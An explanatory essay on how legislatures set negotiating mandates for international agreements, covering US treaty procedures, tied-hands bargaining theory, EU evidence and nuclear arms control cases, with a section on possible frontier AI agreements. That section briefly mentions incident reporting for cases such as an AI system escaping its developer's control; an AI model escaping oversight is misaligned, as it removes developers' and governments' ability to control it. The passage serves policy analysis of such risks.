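# How legislatures set terms for international AI agreements before they are negotiated

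## What a negotiating mandate is and which forms it takes

On 25 July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), which described the kinds of climate agreement the United States should not sign. Governments were due to negotiate a climate agreement in Kyoto, Japan, five months later.

What the Senate issued that day was a negotiating mandate: a legislature's statement, made before or during talks, of what an international agreement must or must not contain. A mandate may or may not bind in law. This one did not, and the president remained free to sign what he liked. Legislatures also use mandates to ask for agreements. The Congressional Research Service, in *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), names the North Atlantic Treaty and the founding articles of the World Bank among those that non-binding recommendations and resolutions helped to set in motion. (The Service is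 the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

Legislatures set mandates because they normally vote only after governments have finished negotiating the text and other countries have signed it. By then they can only approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions. A mandate comes while negotiators can still change the text. The US Constitution seems to give the Senate a similar early role, since the president makes treaties with its "Advice and Consent", and many scholars take "advice" to mean consultation during the talks. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, recounts that George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to discuss proposed treaties with Native nations in the South, and that the visit reportedly frustrated him so much that he vowed never to do it again. Early presidents soon settled into negotiating first and going to the Senate afterwards.

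### From a letter to an instruction

The weakest mandate is a letter. Any group of legislators can write to the president, or to a foreign government, about the terms they would accept, and as a rule nobody has to act on it. In American law, a letter can sometimes force the disclosure of an agreement, though not its terms. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. A 2022 amendment extended the law to some non-binding agreements, including those requested in a letter to the Secretary of State from the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee. The senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to seek the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary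 then supplied the diplomatic notes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

A sense resolution states the opinion of one chamber of Congress, or of both. It never goes to the president for signature and has no legal force. The same words remain an opinion even when they are included in a bill that becomes law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016).

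Congress has more influence when it writes negotiating objectives into a law and attaches a reward, as it has done mainly in trade. Under trade promotion authority, which last expired in 2021, Congress listed the aims it wanted American negotiators to pursue and required the executive branch to notify it before talks began and consult it during them. In return, it offered a fast-track vote on the finished agreement. A president who ignored the objectives risked losing the fast track, but in the view of the Justice Department's lawyers, he could still forgo it and negotiate for something else. Other laws set conditions for an agreement instead of offering a reward. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, authorizes agreements on sharing electronic data only with countries that robustly protect privacy and civil liberties.

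A spending ban limits what officials can do with public money. If Congress refuses to fund the carrying out of an agreement, the agreement may never take effect in practice. Whether Congress may also use its control of funds to keep officials out of the talks is disputed. A ban is less useful against an agreement in which two governments promise to refrain from something, because that may need no appropriation. Congress has also been wary of applying such bans broadly. A 1977 proposal would have kept the Senate from considering funds for any agreement that it regarded as a treaty and had not approved, but the proposal was never adopted.

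Congress can instead pass a review law, which requires the executive branch to submit the agreement's text and wait for a set period before the agreement takes effect. Some review laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, while others block it unless Congress passes a law approving it. A review law usually contains no terms for the agreement, so it counts as a mandate mainly because the negotiators know that a vote may follow.

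The strongest form of mandate is a formal parliamentary instruction. Before the talks, a parliament or one of its committees tells a minister what he or she may accept, and a minister who accepts something else exceeds his or her domestic authority. Some European parliaments use a version of this, but the US Congress has no settled power to do so.

This ranking is by legal force, and a form that ranks lower can have more effect. A sense resolution passed with 95 votes may influence a negotiator more than a statute that offers the president an unneeded reward.

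### Conditions attached after signature

Much of what the Senate does to treaties happens after they are negotiated, so it is not a negotiating mandate. Once the president has signed a treaty and submitted it, senators can attach conditions to their consent. A reservation changes the obligations the United States accepts. An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, and a declaration records the Senate's opinion on a related matter. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. The Senate can also propose amendments to the text, but the other parties have to agree to them. In 1795 it insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty anyway.

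A government that learns of a demand from another country's legislature before signing an agreement can ask for something in exchange. If it learns of the demand only after signing, it has already made its concessions and must accept the change, refuse it or reopen the talks.

Senators sometimes use a condition on one treaty to set terms for the next. When the Senate approved the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it added a declaration that it would consider agreements to limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" only as treaties. The declaration was a condition attached to those treaties after signature, but it was also a mandate for every later arms control negotiation.

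### The American routes and the votes they need

How much a mandate matters depends on whether the legislature will vote on the agreement. In the United States, that depends on which of three routes the president picks. A treaty, in American usage, is an agreement the Senate has approved. An executive agreement also binds the country but does not go through the Senate as a treaty. It can rest on a law, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment does not bind under international law, though it can carry moral and political weight, as the Helsinki Accords of 1975 did.

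| Route | Vote it needs | Binding under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes |
| Executive agreement based on a law | A majority in both houses, before or after the talks | Yes |
| Executive agreement based on an earlier treaty | No new vote | Yes |
| Executive agreement based on the president's own powers | None | Yes |
| Political commitment | None | No |

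The binding routes all create obligations of the same standing in international law, as Brookings (2020), a Washington think tank, explains in a reference sheet. They are therefore equivalent to a foreign government, but the domestic differences between them are large.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 and 34 can block. With 95 voting, as in July 1997, approval would take 64 and 32 could block. Unless the president's party holds two-thirds of the seats, some of the votes have to come from the other party. Opponents may not need 34 votes, because the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before it from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Adding a reservation takes only a simple majority, so 51 senators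 can attach terms the other side dislikes to a treaty that 67 would have approved without them.

Under a review law with a disapproval vote, the president can veto a joint resolution of disapproval, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. With everyone present, 34 senators, the same number that can block a treaty, are therefore enough to save an executive agreement or a political commitment. Congress put the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under a review law of this general type, which applied whether or not the deal was legally binding.

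Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to a scholarly count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Most executive agreements rest on laws in which Congress authorized them in advance. The State Department largely decides whether to use a treaty or an executive agreement, weighing eight factors that include past practice, the risks to the nation as a whole and the preference of Congress. Courts have mostly declined to rule on disputes over that choice.

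Arms control is a partial exception. Presidents have usually concluded arms control agreements as treaties, and a 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the executive from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or with further legislation. In 1972, for example, the United States entered its interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic offensive weapons through an act of Congress, passed by majority vote, rather than as a treaty.

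The president claims to need no permission to make non-binding political commitments. In every published report on non-binding arrangements through July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs, including for a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. Congress now receives the texts of the more significant arrangements, but the reporting law exempts those that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Some scholars suspect that this exemption excludes many arrangements.

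### Why an opinion can matter

A sense resolution is not binding, but the Congressional Research Service reports that foreign governments watch such resolutions closely for shifts in American policy. The simplest reason is that the legislators who vote on a resolution will later vote on the treaty, so the first vote suggests how they will cast the second.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 senators in favour of the resolution, none against and five not voting. If the Clinton administration had brought home a treaty that broke the resolution's terms, it would have needed 62 of those 95 to change their position, even with the support of all five absentees. In the months before Kyoto, one senator said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that exempting developing countries "would surely bring about the treaty's defeat here in the U.S. Senate". The resolution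 states what the United States should not sign but does not threaten to reject such a treaty, so the forecast about the later vote is an inference from the tally.

This inference is stronger in some cases than in others. The resolution needed only a simple majority, whereas blocking a treaty takes a third plus one, so even a resolution that fails 40 to 60 can reveal a blocking minority. One that passes without a recorded vote reveals much less. Because a resolution only states an opinion, a senator who wants a treaty may support a tough one in the hope of better terms and then vote for whatever the negotiators bring back. Elections also change the Senate's membership between the two votes. I expect the inference to be strongest when the vote is lopsided, recorded and recent, and when the terms are specific enough that a senator would have trouble explaining a later change of mind.

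### What an agreement on frontier AI might cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for international agreements on such systems that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. Most of them start with training, the computing-heavy process that produces a model. They regulate any model whose training exceeds a set number of floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, and most are below the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add a still higher one above which nobody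 could.

Proposals for international AI agreements usually also require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acquiring weapons, before developing it further or releasing it. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of national AI safety institutes to oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. They concede that the science of testing is immature and that no current test can certify a system as safe.

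An agreement could also include an incident-reporting rule, under which each government would tell the other about serious accidents or misuse, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Other rules could cover the specialized chips that training requires, including who may buy them, where they are, and perhaps what their owners use them for. Chips attract negotiators because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them much more easily than software.

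Congress's role would depend on which of these subjects an agreement covered. Two governments could set up incident reporting as a political commitment, without a vote in Congress. A limit on training would apply to private companies, so a president who promised one would need legal power over them. If existing law does not provide that power, Congress has to pass a new law, and it then votes on the substance whichever route the president chose for the agreement.

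## When tied hands help a negotiator and when they prevent a deal

A negotiator has tied hands when he or she can truthfully say that the legislature at home would reject anything less than the terms demanded. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this can strengthen the negotiator's position, even though it leaves fewer agreements to choose from. Most later work on how legislatures affect bargaining starts from his argument.

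*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses the sale of a house to show how tied hands can help a negotiator. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, so the buyer gains little by claiming that he would never pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. The seller will accept $16,000 as long as he prefers it to keeping the house. Instead of betting, the buyer could send an agent if a board of directors had authorized the agent to pay at most $16,000 and could not meet again for several months.

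Schelling's political example was Congress. An administration free to make the best deal it can may end up conceding disputed points, because other governments believe it would rather concede than end the talks. If a law fixes the administration's position, and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change the law, the other governments have to take that position as given. The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, and a later edition kept the passage (Schelling, 1980).

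The tactic can also prevent a deal. If the seller has already committed to $19,000 when the buyer commits to $16,000, there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both. Schelling warned that every form of the tactic carries this risk.

### Two tables and two win-sets

Schelling's buyer arranges the constraint himself. A president usually has to take the Senate as it is, but can still use its resistance in the talks. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described such talks as a game at two tables. A head of government faces foreign counterparts at one table, and legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups at the other. Putnam called all the possible agreements that would gain the approval a country needs at home its win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

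A smaller win-set lets a negotiator refuse more of what the other side asks for, but it also makes the two sides' win-sets less likely to overlap. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger its approval. Putnam's example of failure is the negotiation between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands War. One government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, until it became clear that their win-sets did not overlap at all.

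The size of a win-set depends partly on the voting rule. Putnam thought that the two-thirds rule for treaties gives American negotiators more bargaining power but also makes other governments warier of dealing with them. The size also depends on what legislators would lose if the talks failed. Legislators who would lose little will reject more agreements, so he expected a fairly self-sufficient country like the United States to sign fewer agreements than others and to get better terms in them.

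### An example on a scale from 0 to 100

Suppose two governments are negotiating over a number from 0 to 100. The home government wants it high and the other government wants it low. The home executive would accept 40 or more, and the other government would accept 70 or less. Both would accept any number from 40 to 70, and if they choose the midpoint, they settle on 55.

Now the home legislature announces that it will reject anything below 60. The two sides can bargain only between 60 and 70, and splitting the difference gives 65. The home executive, which would have accepted 40, is ten points better off than before. If the legislature demands 75 instead, no number satisfies both sides and the talks fail, although both executives would have accepted 55.

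| Situation | Numbers both sides can accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No demand from a legislature | 40 to 70 | 55 |
| Home legislature demands 60 | 60 to 70 | 65 |
| Home legislature demands 75 | None | No agreement |
| Home legislature demands 60; the other side's legislature refuses to go above 64 | 60 to 64 | 62 |
| Home legislature demands 60; the other side's legislature refuses to go above 50 | None | No agreement |
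| Home legislature demands 60, but the executive needs no vote | 40 to 70 | 55 |

Between 40 and 70, each extra point the legislature demands raises the result by half a point. The best demand is therefore just under 70, but a slightly higher one would prevent any agreement. A legislature could go close to the other side's limit if it knew where that limit was, but legislatures rarely know it.

Suppose the other side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80, and the negotiators learn it only during the talks. With no demand, the result averages 55, which is 15 points above the executive's minimum. A demand of 60 always leaves room for a deal and raises the average gain to 25 points. A demand of 70 prevents a deal half the time. The deals reached average 72.5, but if a failure counts as a gain of zero, the average gain is only about 16 points. A demand of 75 prevents a deal three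 times in four, and the average gain falls to about 9 points, less than with no demand.

A constraint on the other side can cancel the advantage. If the foreign legislature refuses to go above 64, the result is 62. If it refuses to go above 50, no outcome is acceptable to both legislatures.

The other side may also suspect that the legislature is bluffing. Suppose the other side can make one final offer, either 55 or 65. If it offers 65, the legislature approves, and the other side ends up 5 points inside its own limit. If it offers 55, it ends up 15 points inside its limit if the legislature was bluffing and gets nothing if the demand was real. The lower offer is the better gamble unless the other side thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the demand is real. If it offers 55 and the demand was real, both sides lose an agreement they could have had.

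An executive that can conclude the agreement without a vote can go back to its own minimum of 40, and the result returns to 55. The legislature's demand may still have some effect if ignoring it would harm the executive politically. If that harm is equivalent to losing 4 points on the scale, the executive will refuse anything below 44, and the result is 57. The agreement is then two points better, but the political harm leaves the executive two points worse off overall than if the legislature had made no demand.

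### What the gain depends on

The executive gains at 65 only if the other side believes that the legislature will keep to its demand. A scheduled vote helps, and so does a calendar that leaves no time to reconsider. Schelling pointed out that the seller in his house example could pay the third person to release the buyer from the bet. Governments try something similar when they lobby each other's legislatures. Putnam mentions Japanese officials on Capitol Hill and British diplomats who cultivated Irish-American leaders. If the foreign government can persuade enough senators to accept 55, the president's hands are no longer tied.

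The constraint also has to be visible to the other side, and governments are poor judges of each other's domestic politics. At Bonn in 1978, the leaders of the large Western economies agreed on a package of economic measures. Putnam found that their negotiators had usually been wrong about the politics of the other countries. President Carter tried to convince the German chancellor that he could not lift controls on US oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. He sent Senator Byrd to Bonn before the summit and then explained his political problems to the chancellor at length in private.

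A constraint is worth less if the negotiator can evade it. The negotiator can choose a route that needs no vote, or change the subject of the talks so that nobody can easily compare the result with the demand. In Schelling's example, a union that has insisted on a certain wage accepts fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. Vague wording also makes evasion easier, and the other side may exploit it too. If "proportionate contributions" has several meanings, a foreign negotiator can argue that the offer already meets the demand.

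Schelling expected demands that rest on a principle to hold better than demands for a particular number. A union can more easily explain why it insists on pay that keeps up with the cost of living than why it insists on $2.07 and would reject $2.02. The Jackson amendment of 1972, which asked for equality with the Soviet Union in the next arms treaty, had this advantage. A demand based on principle must still be one the other side can accept. If the other side's limit is 70, even a fully credible demand for 75 will not produce a deal.

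Publicity makes the constraint visible but also makes retreat harder. A negotiator who rallies the public behind a demand may later find that the public rejects a compromise. Schelling noted that two parties who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret. A public mandate from a legislature makes such secrecy less useful, because the other side and the voters at home can compare the agreement with the mandate.

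### Promises that other governments can believe

A foreign government also needs to know what the legislature will approve. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a government's promises become more believable when its legislature takes part early. Other governments can then learn what the legislators will support, and the legislators are less likely to obstruct the agreement later.

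Putnam had described the problem that early involvement could solve. He distinguished a government that breaks its word because it gains by cheating from one that cannot keep its word because its legislature refuses to approve the deal. In the Kennedy Round trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs practice, but Congress did not agree. At Bonn, the other governments worried a good deal about whether Carter could keep his commitments on energy.

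Such doubts hurt the doubted government, because an agreement that its legislature may reject is worth less to the other side, which will ask for more in return. Putnam added that the other side also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. In the example, suppose that the other side has to give up 2 points to prepare for the agreement before the home legislature votes. An agreement at 65 is worth 5 points to it, so it will sign only if it thinks approval is at least 40 percent likely. It has much more reason to think so if the legislature has said it would approve 60 or more than if the legislature has said only what it would reject.

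Early involvement is riskier when the legislature fixes a single acceptable outcome. Putnam imagined a group of voters choosing between agreement A, agreement B and no agreement:

- 45 percent prefer A to no agreement, and no agreement to B.
- 45 percent prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A.
- 10 percent like B best, then A, and no agreement least.

Agreements A and B would each pass by 55 to 45 if voted on alone. If the same people vote on an instruction before the talks, B beats A by 55 to 45. An instruction to accept only B would then stop the negotiator from signing A, even though the group would have approved it. If the other country can accept only A, there is no deal. A legislature divided in this way could approve neither agreement under a two-thirds rule.

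This makes a list of minimum terms safer than a complete design. It also means a divided legislature can be easier to deal with than a united one. If 90 percent of legislators had wanted A and preferred no agreement to B, only A could have passed.

### What the formal models added

The result in the numerical example depends on the assumption that negotiators split the difference. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution instead, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With no legislature involved, the product is (x − 40) × (70 − x), which is largest at 55, the same answer as before. Suppose the legislature rules out everything below 60, while the executive's gains are still measured from 40. Among the remaining numbers, the product is largest at 60, so the legislature gets only its minimum. A demand of 50 would have no effect,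 because 55 would still be available. The result is 65 only if the legislature's demand becomes the point from which the executive's own gains are measured, as Schelling's bet did for the buyer.

In 1997, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff applied the Nash bargaining solution to a model in which governments and legislatures each have a preferred policy, and derived predictions with and without domestic constraints. Butler's *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* (2004) objected that some compromise should be expected, which the Nash solution does not allow in a simple linear model like theirs. The disagreement affects estimates of how much a legislature's demand helps its negotiator, even when everyone knows the demand is real.

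Most early models constrained only one negotiator, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, constrained both. In the model, when one negotiator faced a tough constraint and the other a weak or moderate one, the first got a better deal than if neither had been constrained, and the second got a worse one. This supports Schelling's argument, but only when the constraint is tougher than the other side's. When information is incomplete, the model can produce the opposite result, so the effect depends heavily on what each side knows.

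The same problem arises when a negotiator considers deliberately giving someone at home a veto. Mo found in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* that whether to do so depends on what the foreign government knows and on how closely the negotiator and the veto holder agree. A veto holder who wants quite different things may block agreements the negotiator would have liked. Humphreys argues more generally in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set can rule out good agreements along with bad ones. This effect is easy to miss on a one-dimensional scale where the executive and the legislature both want a higher number. Real agreements cover several subjects, and a legislature may insist on the one that matters least to the president.

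Humphreys also questioned the assumption in most earlier models that a legislature accepts any agreement it prefers to none, which leaves a legislature that badly needs a deal with no influence. In his model, the legislature can reject an acceptable agreement in the hope of a better one in the next round. Putnam thought that such a hope might explain Senator Lodge's opposition to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. When delay hurts everyone in Humphreys's model, the need for approval helps the negotiator in a wide range of cases, except in extreme ones where the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

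Other theorists became less confident. *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process* recounts that many articles had made rather strong predictions before two political scientists, Hammond and Prins, worked through every possible combination of preferences. According to Humphreys, an early version of that work found that the need for approval could help or hurt either negotiator, or both. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) models two parties who both try to bind themselves. A party that backs down suffers a penalty, which depends on what each party has demanded. Parties that know each other well agree at once, but the model also has outcomes in which agreement comes only after a delay. Delay is probably a greater risk for two governments with little experience of bargaining over a subject.

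### What happened in actual negotiations

The evidence that tied hands help a negotiator is weaker than the theory would predict. A 1993 volume of case studies co-edited by Putnam covered topics including American trade disputes with Brazil and Japan, policy towards Central America, and developing countries' talks with the International Monetary Fund. Its concluding chapter reported that leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately and seldom gained much when they did. They apparently valued their freedom of action more than Schelling's argument suggests they should. The case studies can trace what negotiators believed, but they cannot show how often a constraint works, because the editors chose the cases.

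The European Union offers more systematic data, because many governments negotiate the same text under different rules at home. Hug and Koenig (2002) compared the obstacles to approval in the 15 states that negotiated the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, and criticized earlier research for neglecting the exact approval procedures. Governments with tougher constraints at home did better at keeping unwelcome issues out of the treaty. This is some of the clearest support for Schelling, although keeping an issue out is a smaller success than winning better terms. König and Slapin (2004) examined the same talks using models in which governments can amend a proposal and models in which they can only accept or reject it. A credible threat to reject a proposal helps a government more when it cannot amend the proposal.

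The results are less favourable for everyday EU legislation. In *Nash versus Schelling?*, Bailer and Schneider (2006) compared a standard Nash bargaining model, which ignores domestic constraints, with several versions that include them, to see which best predicted the laws the EU adopted. The versions with constraints did not predict much better than the standard model. The most accurate of them combined institutional constraints with ideological differences. Ideological differences alone predicted poorly, as did governments' threats during the talks.

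Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, opposed an EU directive that would allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate. That pressure helped them delay the directive for years and get part of what they wanted, but the final text still permitted some of those fats and kept the exceptions for British and Irish milk chocolate.

Governments also hold back from using their power. *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) examines why EU states with a veto usually support changes that move policy away from their own position. In a simple two-level model, they should block such changes or demand something in return. They may be getting concessions on other laws, which a study of one law at a time would miss.

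It is also unclear how to measure success. Bailer and Schneider compared predicted outcomes with actual ones. A comparison of 111 EU laws published by LSE (2022) instead counts the edits needed to turn an institution's opening text into the final law, and treats fewer edits as more success. This measure is easy to apply consistently, but a single changed number can matter more than a page of rewording, and an institution that opened with modest demands will look successful.

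Theory and evidence differ mainly because of what the other side can verify. Schelling's buyer can show the seller a certified bet, but a government in real talks makes claims about its parliament that others have heard before and cannot easily check, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The poor predictive record of threats fits this explanation. The datasets also leave out talks that never began because everyone expected a legislature to reject the result, so they provide little evidence of how often constraints prevent agreements.

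EU legislation is also an imperfect guide to what the US Senate can do. EU governments meet often and can return a concession within a month, while a treaty between two rival powers may be the only one on its subject for a decade. A foreign government can also verify a recorded Senate vote much more easily than a minister's account of opposition at home. Both differences should make tied hands more effective for American negotiators than for European ministers, but they should also make it harder to recover after demanding more than the other side can accept. The EU data cannot be used to test either expectation.

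## Nuclear arms control: four mandates from 1963 to 2010

American arms control treaties are a closer test of a mandate than EU legislation. Four times between 1963 and 2010, members of Congress put terms for a nuclear agreement in writing before the president had concluded one. The resulting treaty is weak evidence of their influence, because presidents often wanted the same terms anyway. A better test is to compare what the executive sought shortly before the mandate with what it sought afterwards.

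### Dodd, Humphrey and the limited test ban

By the spring of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years. All three said they wanted to ban every kind of test, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones. Distant seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three visits a year as spying. A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the Americans would settle for two to four inspections. The American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten.

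On 27 May 1963, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, and his main partner, Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, submitted a resolution that set aside the problem of underground tests. WSB-TV (1963), an Atlanta station, had filmed the two men discussing a test ban six days earlier. The resolution proposed that the United States offer the Soviet Union a ban on all tests that contaminate the atmosphere or the oceans. If the Soviet government refused, the United States would stop such tests anyway, for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Underground testing would continue. Finney (1963), in *34 Senators Ask New Push by U.S. to Limit A-Tests*, reported that the resolution urged an "energetic" American programme of underground tests, which might push the Soviet government to accept inspections in exchange for ending such tests.

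That report's headline gives the number of sponsors as 34. Humphrey (1963), in *Minnesota Radio Tape of May 28, 1963*, counted 32, including himself and Dodd, perhaps from an earlier list. The Senate never voted on the resolution, so the list of sponsors is the only evidence the resolution provides of how senators would have voted on a treaty.

Dodd was the more surprising of the two because he and Humphrey had differed sharply over whether the administration's proposals for a total ban were adequate, and he still doubted that the Senate would approve a total ban on those terms. Senator Frank Church had doubts too. He had told a Harvard audience that March that the Senate would probably reject a test ban treaty that year, though he did not consider the Senate the main obstacle, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*.

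The offer the senators wanted was an old one. The Eisenhower administration had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961. In August 1962 their negotiators put forward a complete draft treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and underwater. The Soviet Union rejected all three proposals. Goodby explains in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Soviet leaders expected the Western powers to have a technical advantage in underground testing. He worked on the test ban talks for the agency, which Congress had created in 1961. Humphrey admitted in his radio talk that he had no evidence the Soviet answer would be friendlier this time.

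The senators' fallback was newer. In a speech on 10 June, two weeks after Dodd submitted the resolution, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, which is close to the pledge the senators had described. The timing does not prove that he took the idea from them. Finney noted that the administration had not openly endorsed the resolution, but that the resolution fitted the White House's emerging strategy of pressuring the Soviet Union, so the senators may have taken the idea from the White House. Either way, Kennedy could make the pledge at less political risk once a third of the Senate, including a well-known sceptic, had asked for it.

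Kennedy's instructions to his envoy, Averell Harriman, still put a comprehensive treaty first. Khrushchev ruled that out when the talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, by withdrawing his earlier acceptance of two or three inspections. The negotiators then turned to the draft of August 1962 and made two changes. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty. Neither clause appeared in Dodd's resolution. The Soviet side also wanted a non-aggression pact, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes Harriman's conclusion that Khrushchev would go ahead without one. The three governments initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July.

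The administration had meanwhile been working to gain the Senate's support. Officials met on 21 July to discuss possible problems in Congress and reported that most key senators supported the treaty. Kennedy then included several senators in the delegation to the signing in Moscow. The military was harder to persuade. Goodby records that the heads of the armed services individually declared in July that the treaty was not in the national interest, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff eventually reported no major problems with it. Kennedy put his assurances in a letter, which the Republican leader in the Senate, Everett Dirksen, read to his colleagues. In the debate printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, senators relied on promises that underground tests would continue, the weapons laboratories would stay strong, and the country would be ready to resume atmospheric testing. The sponsors of Dodd's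 resolution had already asked for continued underground testing and for readiness in May. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80–19, 14 votes more than it needed.

The resolution therefore had little effect on the terms, which the two Western governments had drafted nine months earlier. It probably did more to help the treaty win approval, by showing that a limited ban had supporters on both sides of the earlier argument. Goodby lists "substantial congressional support" among the causes of the treaty, but he gives more weight to Kennedy's personal interest, pressure from Macmillan and his own agency. He adds that the Cuban missile crisis is generally thought to be the main reason Khrushchev returned to the subject. As a former official, Goodby can be expected to favor his agency, but he had no similar reason to understate Congress's role.

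Writers disagree more about whether the limited goal was a good one. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but also a sign of a deeper failure to ban all testing. The New York Review of Books was harsher in 1970, calling the treaty an outstanding example of disarmament talks as a theatre of delusion. Total testing increased after the treaty. Dodd had expected governments to extend the ban in stages as detection improved, but they did not do so for another 33 years.

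The Senate tried the same method again ten years later. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 67* lists 32 sponsors, again including Humphrey, for a 1973 request that the president promote negotiations on a comprehensive ban. President Nixon did not want such a ban, and in 1974 he signed a treaty that allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The biggest difference between the two attempts was the president's policy, since the resolutions had almost the same number of sponsors and equally little legal force.

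### Jackson's demand for equality

On 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the two countries' missiles at unequal levels for five years. Two years later, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal levels at Vladivostok.

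| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total, Interim Agreement of 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, Vladivostok 1974 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Missiles with multiple warheads, Vladivostok 1974 | 1,320 | 1,320 |

Under the 1972 agreement, either side could replace old land-based missiles with new submarine-launched ones without changing its total. The United States, for example, could dismantle 54 Titan missiles and add three submarines to its 41.

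The Soviet total was 38 percent higher, but the freeze did not cover warheads or bombers, and the United States had about three times as many bombers. American missiles were also beginning to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Critics focused on the terms of the deal. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points defending the agreements, claimed American superiority in warheads and urged people to compare the deal with what would happen without one. The freeze interrupted a rapid rise in Soviet launcher numbers and left the main American programmes alone. An analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) notes that this argument depended on a forecast of Soviet forces five years ahead and deliberately left out the levels at which the talks had started.

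Fair terms were hard to define. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* points out that the United States had to defend distant allies in Europe and Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, so the two countries needed different weapons.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed a simpler standard, which was whatever limit applied to the other side. The Interim Agreement needed an act of Congress, so Jackson added his standard as an amendment to that act. The amendment "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it by 56–35 on 14 September 1972 and then passed the whole resolution by 88–2. The amendment became law, but only as a request to the president. The text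 is in Public Law 92-448, which *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973) reprints.

The White House supported him, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. The president gave up little by doing so, since the amendment applied only to the next agreement and did not change the one he had just signed. The article reports that Congress also committed itself to a vigorous programme of weapons research and development.

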